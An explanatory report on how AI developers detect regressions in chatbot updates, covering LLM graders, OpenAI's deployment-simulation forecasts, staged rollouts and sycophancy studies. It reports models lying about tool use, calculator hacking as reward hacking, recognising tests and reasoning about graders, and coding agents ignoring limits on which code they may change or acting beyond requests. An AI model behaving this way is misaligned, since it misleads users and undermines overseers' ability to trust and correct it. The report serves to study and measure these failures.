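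Checking an A/B test repeatedly as results come in also raises the false-alarm rate. If engineers look at five equally spaced points and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. They can keep it at 5% by planning the five looks in advance and requiring significance at about the 1.6% level each time.

Another sensible response to an alarm is to repeat the test with new prompts, since chance differences tend not to recur. The largest of many drops is also likely to be an overestimate. After the preliminary experiment, Kaplan wrote new questions for the two aspects of behaviour that had changed most. The 18-point fall shrank to 12 points on the new questions, so the change was real but probably smaller than it first appeared.

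### When a model does the grading

People can't read every response in a large test, so developers often have another language model grade them. Its mistakes distort the measured pass rate. Let q₁ be the share of good responses that the grader passes, and q₀ the share of bad responses that it fails. If the true pass rate is θ, the measured rate is

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a grader that fails 10% of good responses and passes 30% of bad ones. With that grader, a true fall in the share of good responses from 70% to 67% looks like a fall from 72% to 70.2%. Detecting this 1.8-point change takes about 10,000 prompts per version if each version is tested on a separate set of prompts.

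Lee and colleagues estimate the grader's error rates from responses that people have also labelled, then solve the equation for θ:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

This recovers the correct rates on average, but it magnifies the random error as well as the difference, so the company still needs the larger sample.

Grader errors matter even more for rare behaviour. Suppose 0.1% of responses contain a fault, and the grader catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of normal responses. It flags about 1.09% of all responses, more than nine in ten of them wrongly. If the fault becomes twice as common, the share of flagged responses rises only to 1.18%. A grader that misses half the cases also doubles the upper bound from the rule of three. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) developed a test for certifying that a failure rate is below a limit despite such errors. They found that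 the test performed significantly worse with estimates of the grader's error rates than it would with the exact rates.

Kaplan is less worried about graders when the aim is to detect a change, because a grader's biases should largely cancel if it makes the same mistakes on both versions. In Kaplan's experiments, the grader contributed between 2% and 16% of the variability, and most of the rest came from randomness in the models' answers. Adding questions would therefore have helped more than improving the grader.

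In a safety test with three graders, Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that the choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the result, and that adding more test items would not have reduced this part. This seems to be the opposite of Kaplan's finding because the two studies measured different things. Kaplan compared models using one grader, whereas Messing measured how much a result depends on which grader the tester picks. Kaplan's figure is more relevant to a before-and-after comparison, and Messing's to a claim that a model misbehaves in, say, 2% of conversations.

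Kaplan's argument depends on the grader treating both versions alike, which may not be true. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured graders by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that is no better than guessing. On a set of biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on a Qwen model's answers but only 0.09 on those of Google's Gemma. When Fiedler corrected both models' results with error rates estimated from only one, the comparison could rank the worse model higher with high confidence.

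The same thing could happen with a chatbot update. Suppose the new version's wrong answers are more persuasive, so the grader in Lee and colleagues' example passes 40% of them, up from 30%. If the true pass rate falls from 70% to 67%, the measured rate rises from 72% to 73.5%. Comparing a model with itself can't reveal this problem, because both sets of answers have the same style. People need to check a sample of the grades for each version. The company should also keep the old responses so it can regrade both versions if it changes the grader.

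### What more prompts cannot fix

A larger sample makes a test's results more precise, but only for the behaviours the test already measures. Developers choose those behaviours when they build a regression suite, a fixed collection of tests that they rerun after every change. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) proposes building the suite from a list of risks: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability after updates, and deliberate misuse. Each risk gets its own tests, such as questions with known answers or prompts designed to provoke a policy violation. This is more systematic than adding a test after each incident, but Zhou doesn't measure how many regressions such a suite would catch. The list was also designed for software in fields such as clinical research, and it doesn't include flattery.

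A suite can miss a change in the behaviour it tests if it runs the model under the wrong settings. Kaplan trained a Qwen model on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, and compared it with one trained only on good advice. When both models reasoned before answering, their results on the self-interest questions differed by 1.2 points, which was within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the model trained on mostly harmful advice gave 30 points fewer acceptable answers than the other. Asking more questions with reasoning on would only have measured the very small difference more precisely.

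If OpenAI had run its April 2025 release tests on ten times as many prompts, it would have estimated the model's ability in mathematics and coding more precisely, but it still would not have measured flattery.

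## Can replaying real conversations predict how a new model will behave?

A company with millions of users can draw test prompts from what people really ask instead of inventing them all. OpenAI runs an unreleased model on past conversations and counts how often it misbehaves, a method it calls deployment simulation. In the company's own tests, when a kind of misbehaviour became much more or less common after a release, the simulation had usually predicted the direction of the change. But its forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave were no more accurate overall than assuming no change from the previous model.

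### How the simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's method in five steps:

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
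3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, then freeze the instructions for the language models that grade the replies. The share of replies that a grader flags for a behaviour is the forecast for that behaviour.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

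Suppose a user asked the current model to plan a trip and then asked whether a cheaper hotel had rooms. The simulation keeps the conversation through that last question, and the candidate model answers it. If the candidate claims to have checked a booking site but didn't, the grader flags the reply as lying about tools. If the grader flags 20 of 100,000 simulated replies for this, the forecast rate of this behaviour is 20 per 100,000.

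The fifth step can show that the forecast was wrong. Developers can't check a score on difficult prompts this way, because it doesn't predict how often a behaviour will occur in ordinary use.

OpenAI had used earlier versions of the method before two launches. It tested GPT-5.2 Thinking for deception on representative ChatGPT prompts and estimated how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would produce prohibited content, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The company said its earlier research could predict whether a rate would rise very sharply.

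### How OpenAI tested the forecasts

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed automatically. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer.

The sample excludes temporary chats and conversations from people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It also excludes conversations from OpenAI employees, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, programmers using the API, and users of Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. For technical reasons, it has no conversations with attached files, so the results don't show how well the method would work for, say, someone who uploads a contract and asks what it means.

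For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of prohibited content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine included lying about tools, making up facts and claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. GPT-5 Thinking did all the grading, before and after release.

The grader's mistakes would therefore appear in both the forecast and the outcome. An accurate forecast shows only that OpenAI could predict how often its grader would flag misbehaviour, which may differ from how often the model misbehaved.

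The team preregistered its forecasts, publicly recording them and its planned analysis before seeing the results, so that it could not adjust its predictions to fit the outcome. It registered the first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts, which became the main ones, on 20 April. The researchers say that none of them looked at the outcomes until the next day. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were entirely retrospective.

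OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts preregistered but doesn't mention the later update.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

This table shows four of the better forecasts for GPT-5.4, followed by four of the worse ones. All figures are cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
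|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Mentioning in its reasoning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

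The forecast for lying about tools is the most impressive. The rate more than tripled, and OpenAI could have known this before release.

Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with OpenAI's difficult-prompt tests, which are built from conversations that earlier models handled badly. Across three releases, 13 rates of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Neither method predicted the rise in sexual content from 53.0 per 100,000 with GPT-5.1 to 88.7 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2.

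The evidence for this gap is weaker than it looks. Three of the difficult-prompt test's six misses were for extremist content, where no model had failed any prompt, so the test predicted no change and the researchers counted that as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation is right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult-prompt test in 7. Over all 13 cases, the two methods differed on five, and the simulation was right each time. If the methods were equally good, one of them would be right on all five about 6% of the time. Another weakness is that nine of the 13 cases come from the retrospective forecasts.

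For smaller changes, neither method was much better than guessing. In the published results, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 8 of 14 cases and the difficult prompts did so in 9 of 14.

OpenAI reasonably argues that large changes matter most, but it can identify them only after release. Someone deciding whether to launch a model has 20 forecasts and doesn't know which of them are for large changes, where the method works well.

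### The difficulty of beating "no change"

The simplest possible forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. The team's main preregistered claim was that the simulation would do better than this. To score a forecast, it used

loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

where p is the forecast rate, N the number of real replies checked and K the number flagged. The loss is lower when the forecast made the observed count more probable. The team averaged the difference in loss over the 20 behaviours.

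| Version of the forecasts | Compared with "no change" | Compared with difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | Better on 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | Better on 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| Updated after release, before anyone saw the outcomes | Better on 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | Better on 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| After the team corrected its errors | Better on 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | Better on 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

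The simulation's average loss in the final analysis was slightly higher than that of "no change". If the two methods were equally good, the simulation would do at least this well about two times in three (p = 0.66), so the claim that it predicts better than "no change" failed. The simulation did better than the difficult prompts, but the researchers advise against treating this as confirmed because they made the last corrections after seeing the outcomes. The only forecasts that OpenAI registered before release did not significantly beat either alternative.

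One correction fixed a copying mistake that had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, making "no change" look much worse than it was. The researchers disclosed the mistake, and fixing it counted against their own method. The correction also shows how much the average depends on a few common behaviours. The simulation would have come out ahead if the team had left fabricated facts out of the average, while leaving out lying about tools would have put it much further behind.

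Other summaries of accuracy have a similar weakness. Across the three releases, the forecasts and the measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI gives a median error of 1.5×, equivalent to forecasting 15 cases when there are 10. But fabricated facts are always far more common than extremist content, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast also gives a median error of about 1.5×.

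A forecast of "no change" can never warn a company of a regression, so a better test of the simulation is how useful its warnings would have been. Suppose OpenAI had investigated any behaviour for which the forecast rate for GPT-5.4 was at least 1.5 times GPT-5.2's measured rate. Only lying about tools would have qualified, and that warning would have been correct. But the rule would have missed at least five other behaviours that also rose by a factor of 1.5 or more, including hate, emotional reliance and calculator hacking.

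OpenAI could have done somewhat better by simulating both models, so that errors in the simulation affected both sides of the comparison. Simulated hate rose from 14.3 to 25.1 per 100,000, enough to trigger the rule, and simulated extremism only just triggered it too.

Williams and colleagues write that the forecasts can inform the decision to release a model, but they don't propose a level at which a forecast should block release.

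### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. For example, a user might ask for the total cost of three train tickets, and the model might add the prices in the browser tool and present the answer as the result of a web search. Even if the total is right, the user gets a false impression of where it came from.

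OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, where it was the most common kind of misalignment OpenAI measured in any of these releases. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast was below GPT-5.2's rate, so it would have reassured OpenAI even though the rate was tripling. The researchers accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

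Calculator hacking is also OpenAI's main evidence that the method can discover new problems. The team found the behaviour by running its automated audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1, but only after the model was in use and the behaviour was already known. The paper makes this clear by saying that the audit "would have surfaced" the behaviour before release. OpenAI's announcement uses similar wording in one place, but elsewhere it says the simulation "was able to surface calculator hacking before release", which readers could easily take to mean that OpenAI caught the problem before the model's release.

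It is also only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common, so it was easier to find than a rare one would be. The researchers call it limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity.

They also predicted that no new kind of misalignment would appear in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's replies, and their audit of real conversations after release found none. In a sample of 700,000, a behaviour at that rate should appear about 20 times and would almost certainly appear at least 10 times. The audit therefore confirms the prediction only if it finds every new behaviour that appears 10 times or more.

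OpenAI tested something close to this assumption for a different monitor, which looks for misbehaviour by coding agents. The GPT-5.5 report describes removing one known category at a time from the monitor's instructions, so that the monitor had to recognise the behaviour without a description. The monitor still gave 95% of the serious cases a severity of at least 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. But it gave fewer than half of them a 3, and OpenAI's reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4. So the monitor could flag an unfamiliar problem without anyone reading the case.

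### Why some forecasts were far off

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people talk to the new model about different things. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by having GPT-5.4 replay some of its own conversations as well as GPT-5.2's.

When GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations, the model and the kind of conversation are the same as in real use, so any difference from its measured rates must come from the simulation's set-up or from chance. When GPT-5.4 replays both sets of conversations in the same set-up, only the conversations differ. The set-up caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5× instead of 21×.

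The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the real product's. They say they have since fixed this, but the paper has no new forecasts to show how much the fix helped. The mismatch also limits which regressions a simulation can find, because a replay that bypasses the production servers can't reveal a fault in them, such as the routing error that affected Claude in August 2025.

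Removing personal details may distort the results too. In the GPT-5.5 report, OpenAI forecast a rise in fabricated facts but suspected that its software for removing personal details was causing false positives. It described its forecasts of prohibited content as "still experimental" and said their biases were sometimes significant.

The rate of a typical behaviour changed more from week to week within a single release than from one release to the next. A new release made the bigger difference only for the behaviours that changed most. The researchers could not tell how much of the weekly variation came from users, because OpenAI also changed the system prompt and made other adjustments between releases.

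This is a problem for any company that compares misbehaviour before and after a launch. If it releases a model in the week that schools reopen and made-up facts become more common, the new model may be worse, or it may just be getting more homework questions. Replaying the same conversations with both models removes that ambiguity. The weekly variation also suggests that forecasts should use the most recent conversations available, whereas the team had sampled from a longer period.

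### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. The OpenAI team measured it in three ways, using GPT-5.2. First, it gave complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was real or a test. Second, it searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Third, it looked for "metagaming", a broader category covering any reasoning about oversight, such as what a grader might want.

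| Source | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against the developer) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
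| AIME, a mathematics contest | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

Two other test sets, both private to OpenAI, gave similar results on the first measure (98.9% and 99.5%). The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that the model mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out what it could do or asking for help with schoolwork.

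The 26.8% figure for scheming tests comes almost entirely from one of the 15 tests. That test supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 samples, and the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 43.7% of those 6,000. Eight of the other tests produced no such mentions, according to the detailed results that Williams and colleagues published. The first measure is more consistent across tests, but it shows only that a model can tell tests from real conversations when asked, not that it notices unprompted or changes its behaviour as a result.

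The metagaming results give better evidence of an effect on behaviour. The team had a monitor rate from 0 to 100 how much this reasoning influenced the model's decisions. The average was about 51 in the scheming tests and 73 in the reward-hacking tests, but below 0.1 in both real and simulated conversations.

Simulated conversations therefore look much more like real ones than artificial tests do. But GPT-5.2 was replaying its own earlier conversations. Before a launch, the candidate model would see earlier replies by a different model, and this experiment doesn't show whether it would detect the difference. OpenAI also says that many of its existing tests use real conversations and don't look artificial. Greater realism than artificial tests doesn't explain why the simulation did better than OpenAI's difficult prompts, which also came from real traffic.

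### Replaying the work of coding agents

Replaying a chat is fairly simple because the model only has to write a reply. A coding agent's work is harder to replay. The agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task to read files, run programs and contact other computers, and the files and services will have changed since the original task. Giving an untested model access to the live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict, such as deleting someone's work.

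OpenAI's solution was to have another language model invent the response to each tool call. The team tried this on about 120,000 tasks that its own employees had given to Codex. It gave the simulating model four aids:

- the original record of the task, so that a repeated command could get the same result, including any error
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulating model could run harmless commands
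- a database of past tool calls and their responses
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the team showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4 also generated the simulated tool responses, so a different or stronger judge might detect flaws that it missed. The team also used only tasks for which it had the complete code.

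Realistic tool responses are useful only if they lead to realistic behaviour. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks, its rates of misalignment were, in OpenAI's words, "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. This is encouraging, but it tests only the set-up, not whether a forecast for a new model would match that model's behaviour after release.

OpenAI used this version of the method before it released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It estimated that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, though nearly all the cases were minor. About 0.01% of tasks by each model reached severity 3, and none reached 4. OpenAI then sorted the flagged tasks by what the user had wanted and what the model had done. Compared with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, or started making changes when the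 user had only asked a question. These details are probably more useful to engineers than an overall rate, because they give them specific behaviour to fix.

In its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user had not asked for in coding tasks, although the rates were still low. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, considered the model's readiness to ignore users' restrictions both a practical and a long-term worry. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks and reported about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as for GPT-5.6 Sol.

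### Can outsiders use the method?

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the main study, because the conversations are private. Press coverage has mostly repeated the company's results. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% success rate (12 of 13) in predicting the direction of change, but not the failed comparison with "no change" or the error on calculator hacking. No independent replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

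Outsiders can, however, run a weaker version with public data. WildChat is a collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. The OpenAI team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The resulting predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They also correctly identified which of two models would have the higher rate of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

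Replaying public conversations that are two or three years old works better than one might expect. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that WildChat even reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one. An outside group that replayed public conversations when GPT-5.1 came out might therefore have found the problem, if its audit was good enough.

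Outsiders are also at a disadvantage because OpenAI doesn't let them see its models' full reasoning, and some kinds of misbehaviour are hard to judge without it. A grader can tell from the answer alone that a statement is false, but it needs the reasoning to tell whether the model had identified it as false. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll, who included more models, found a much larger loss of accuracy for one behaviour, concealing uncertainty.

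WildChat worked worst for behaviour involving tools and long tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for the six misalignment categories that depend more on tools and long tasks as for the rest. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6× they report across all the misalignment categories, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but it makes sense that errors were larger for those six.

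They also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model judging answers to 10,000 prompts. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, the two rankings were almost the same. This is surprising because Petri uses invented scenarios designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly be measuring ordinary faults, such as poor judgment about when to refuse. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge produced nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

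### What a replay leaves out

Some failures are too rare for a replay to find. OpenAI puts the practical limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages and continues to use red teaming and tests designed to provoke rare, severe failures. Old conversations also can't contain requests that only a new feature makes possible. For example, if a company gives its chatbot access to users' bank accounts for the first time, its old conversations won't include requests to pay bills.

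Sycophancy was not one of the 20 tracked behaviours. The two closest were encouraging emotional reliance and reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. A grader might have put ChatGPT's praise for the user who had stopped taking medication in the second category, but praise for a soggy cereal cafe fits neither. The automated audit might detect widespread flattery as a new problem, but OpenAI has not tested whether it would.

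A company could add a grader for flattery to this method. If an update raised the share of gushing replies from 2% to 4%, replaying about 1,100 conversations with each version would probably be enough to detect it. In April 2025, OpenAI could have done this with ordinary ChatGPT conversations before the GPT-4o update reached any users. But the results for the two behaviours closest to flattery are discouraging. Both were forecast to be slightly less common in GPT-5.4 than in GPT-5.2, but both became more common. Emotional reliance was three times as common as forecast.

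A replay also stops after one reply, so it can't show how the user would have responded. For example, a user who gets extravagant praise for a business idea might describe a grander plan, get more praise and decide to leave their job. A replay from the start would include only the first of those replies. If it starts later, the earlier replies come from the old model, which may have been more restrained. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts, but they published no figures.

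OpenAI tests separately for problems that build up over a conversation. For GPT-5.5, it used simulated users who responded to the model's answers in long exchanges about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. These users were designed to be difficult, so the results don't show how often such conversations go wrong in ordinary use.

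## What does releasing in stages catch, and what does it miss?

A company can't learn how people respond to a new version by replaying old conversations. It has to let some people use the new version, and releasing in stages limits how many. Staged releases are good at catching faults that make a chatbot slow, broken or obviously strange, but much worse at catching flattery. In an A/B test, which is a common stage, flattery can look like an improvement.

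### How the stages work

In shadow running, the company copies each request and sends it to both versions. The user sees only the old version's answer, but engineers can compare the two. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers who run online services, calls this "teeing". If the copies pass through the production servers, shadow running can reveal faults that a replay misses, such as Anthropic's misrouted requests. But the user's next message responds to the old version's answer, so shadow running can't test how the new version handles a whole conversation. Copies can also have side effects. If a user asks the chatbot to book a table, both versions might book one. Engineers can switch off the booking tool for the copy, but then they can't test how the new version uses it.

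Employees can use the new version for their own work, which may reveal annoyances that no test covers. But employees are not typical users, and at Anthropic two unrelated experiments helped hide the Claude Code bug from them. An opt-in alpha adds outside volunteers, who can explain what bothers them. They are likely to be enthusiasts, so their reactions may not match those of a new or vulnerable user.

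In a canary release, a small share of real traffic goes to the new version (the canary) and the rest stays on the old one (the control). In Google's example, the canary gets 5% of the traffic and fails 20% of those requests. This raises the overall failure rate by 1 percentage point, which limits the damage but could be mistaken for normal variation. Engineers need to measure the two groups separately to see the difference clearly.

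Google also advises running the canary at busy times and comparing the two groups over the same period, rather than comparing results before and after a full switch. In a chatbot, each conversation should stay with one version. Otherwise, the control may have to continue a conversation that already contains a bad reply from the canary.

An A/B test uses the same tools to compare how randomly assigned users react to each version. In a gradual rollout, the company then raises the new version's share of users in steps, pausing at each for a soak period to watch for problems. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?*, written to promote the company's testing software, recommends a first stage of a few hours to a day to find severe problems, such as a fivefold rise in crashes. Later stages have enough users to detect smaller differences.

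A rollback is quickest when the old version is still running. In blue/green deployment, the company keeps two complete copies of the system, so it can return to the old version by redirecting traffic. This takes twice the resources, which for a large language model means a second set of expensive chips.

### One rollout, from 1% to 100%

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, all of whom use it every day. The company plans to give a new version to 1% of them for a week, 10% for another week, 50% for three days and then everyone. It adopts this invented stopping rule:

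- Roll back at once if the new version's error rate stays above twice the old one's for 15 minutes.
- Pause if a planned check finds significantly more complaints, or significantly more replies that automated graders flag.
- Pause if two testers independently describe the same worrying behaviour, however good the measurements look.
- Otherwise, finish the soak period and move to the next stage.

The third condition is a more specific version of OpenAI's promise to act on qualitative warnings.

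Suppose the new version has a fault that each of its users has a 5% chance of encountering on any given day. The company finds the fault on day three and returns everyone to the old version at the end of that day. Someone who has had the new version for t days has a 1 − 0.95ᵗ chance of having encountered the fault.

| Schedule | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | People who meet the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
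| All at once | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.43 million |
| Fast | 1% | 20% | 100% | 600,000 |
| Slow | 1% | 1% | 1% | 14,000 |

On the fast schedule, two-thirds of the people affected got the new version only on the last day.

This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of the slow schedule, because a fault that fewer people meet may take longer to find. Suppose the company recognises the fault only after it has occurred 15,000 times, and then needs 24 hours to switch everyone back. On the slow schedule, it recognises the fault at the end of day three, and the total reaches 20,000 before the rollback is complete. On the fast schedule, it recognises the fault early on day two, but the total reaches 155,000 because the rollout continues while staff prepare to act. With the slow schedule, the company finds the fault almost two days later, but users have about an eighth as many bad experiences.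 The slow schedule also delays improvements. If the new version corrects dangerous medical advice, 99% of users keep getting the old advice for another week.

The first stage can detect fairly small changes if the product has enough users. If 2% of users normally click thumbs-down on a given day, comparing 100,000 users of each version would usually detect a rise to 2.2%. A product with only 100,000 users would have 1,000 in its 1% stage, and the rate would have to more than double to be detected as reliably. For the largest chatbots, what developers measure is therefore likely to matter more than the number of users.

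### Which measurements decide whether a stage passes?

Google recommends ranking measurements by how well they indicate problems users would notice, and using perhaps a dozen at most. The first stage should rely on the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests. The measurement period also has to match the canary's duration, because an hourly error count can make a 30-minute canary fail due to errors that occurred before it started.

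Software can make the decision automatically. Google Cloud's *Introducing Kayenta* describes a tool, developed with Netflix, that runs statistical tests on the chosen measurements and combines the results into one score. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide to the release software that uses Kayenta, suggests starting with a pass mark of 95. A combined score can hide one serious failure. Suppose the score is the percentage of measurements that pass, and one of the 20 measurements is of flattery. A version that fails only that one scores 95 and goes ahead. Blocking any version that fails the flattery test would prevent this.

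Comparing each version only with its predecessor also allows slow deterioration. *Canary Analysis* (2018), an ACM Queue article, says Google's service checks whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control, without trying to establish that either is healthy. If a company allows each update to increase flattering replies by up to 2 percentage points, ten updates that each add 1 point will all pass, though together they add 10 points. A fixed upper limit on the share of flattering replies would catch this, and Google recommends using absolute limits as well as comparisons.

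The standard measurements are response time, errors and how close the system is to full capacity. These work well for many products. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports an estimate by the navigation app Waze that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. But a flattering chatbot reply can arrive quickly and without an error. To detect it, a company has to grade samples of real replies from both the old and new versions or rely on what users think of them.

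### Why users' ratings can favour flattery

Several recent studies have tested whether people like sycophantic answers. The best known is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in March. It reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

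In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people in this experiment who talked to the sycophantic model rated its answers 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.66), an increase of 9%. Their trust in it was 8% to 9% higher, and they were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. They also became 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

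The comparison model was instructed to find fault, so some of the difference may reflect dislike of criticism. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral model that presented several perspectives without taking sides. They had 500 people talk briefly to unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging models in random order. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. In a separate experiment with 391 people, the sycophantic model scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support, but not significantly higher for practical advice or new perspectives.

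In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated answers ranging from critical to extremely sycophantic. They gave neutral or mildly affirming answers higher quality ratings than either critical or sycophantic ones. Users in an A/B test might therefore reject extravagant praise but still favour a moderate shift towards agreement.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also found no extra reward for strong sycophancy. They created four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by giving it different instructions, then had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version. They separately measured how often each version answered factual questions correctly after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong answer.

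| Version | Correct answers under pressure | Result in the user study |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% | Satisfaction lower than for each of the others |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | Highest average satisfaction and trust |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | No significant difference from the ordinary version |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | No significant difference from the ordinary version |

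With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed small differences. The accuracy test and the discussions were also separate tasks, so participants weren't knowingly choosing wrong answers. Still, a company that relied on these ratings would have had reason to reject the accurate version, which scored 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version, but no reason to reject the strongly sycophantic one. An A/B test can therefore approve a sycophantic chatbot or block a fix for sycophancy. The accurate version's tone may partly explain its low ratings, because the instructions affected tone as well as agreement.

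These results make GPT-4o's good A/B result in April 2025 less surprising. Asking users whether the chatbot was fair may not help either, because participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues described the sycophantic and critical models as objective about equally often. It would be safer for developers to treat a rise in satisfaction as good news only if a separate measurement showed that flattery had not risen too.

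### Effects that take longer than the test

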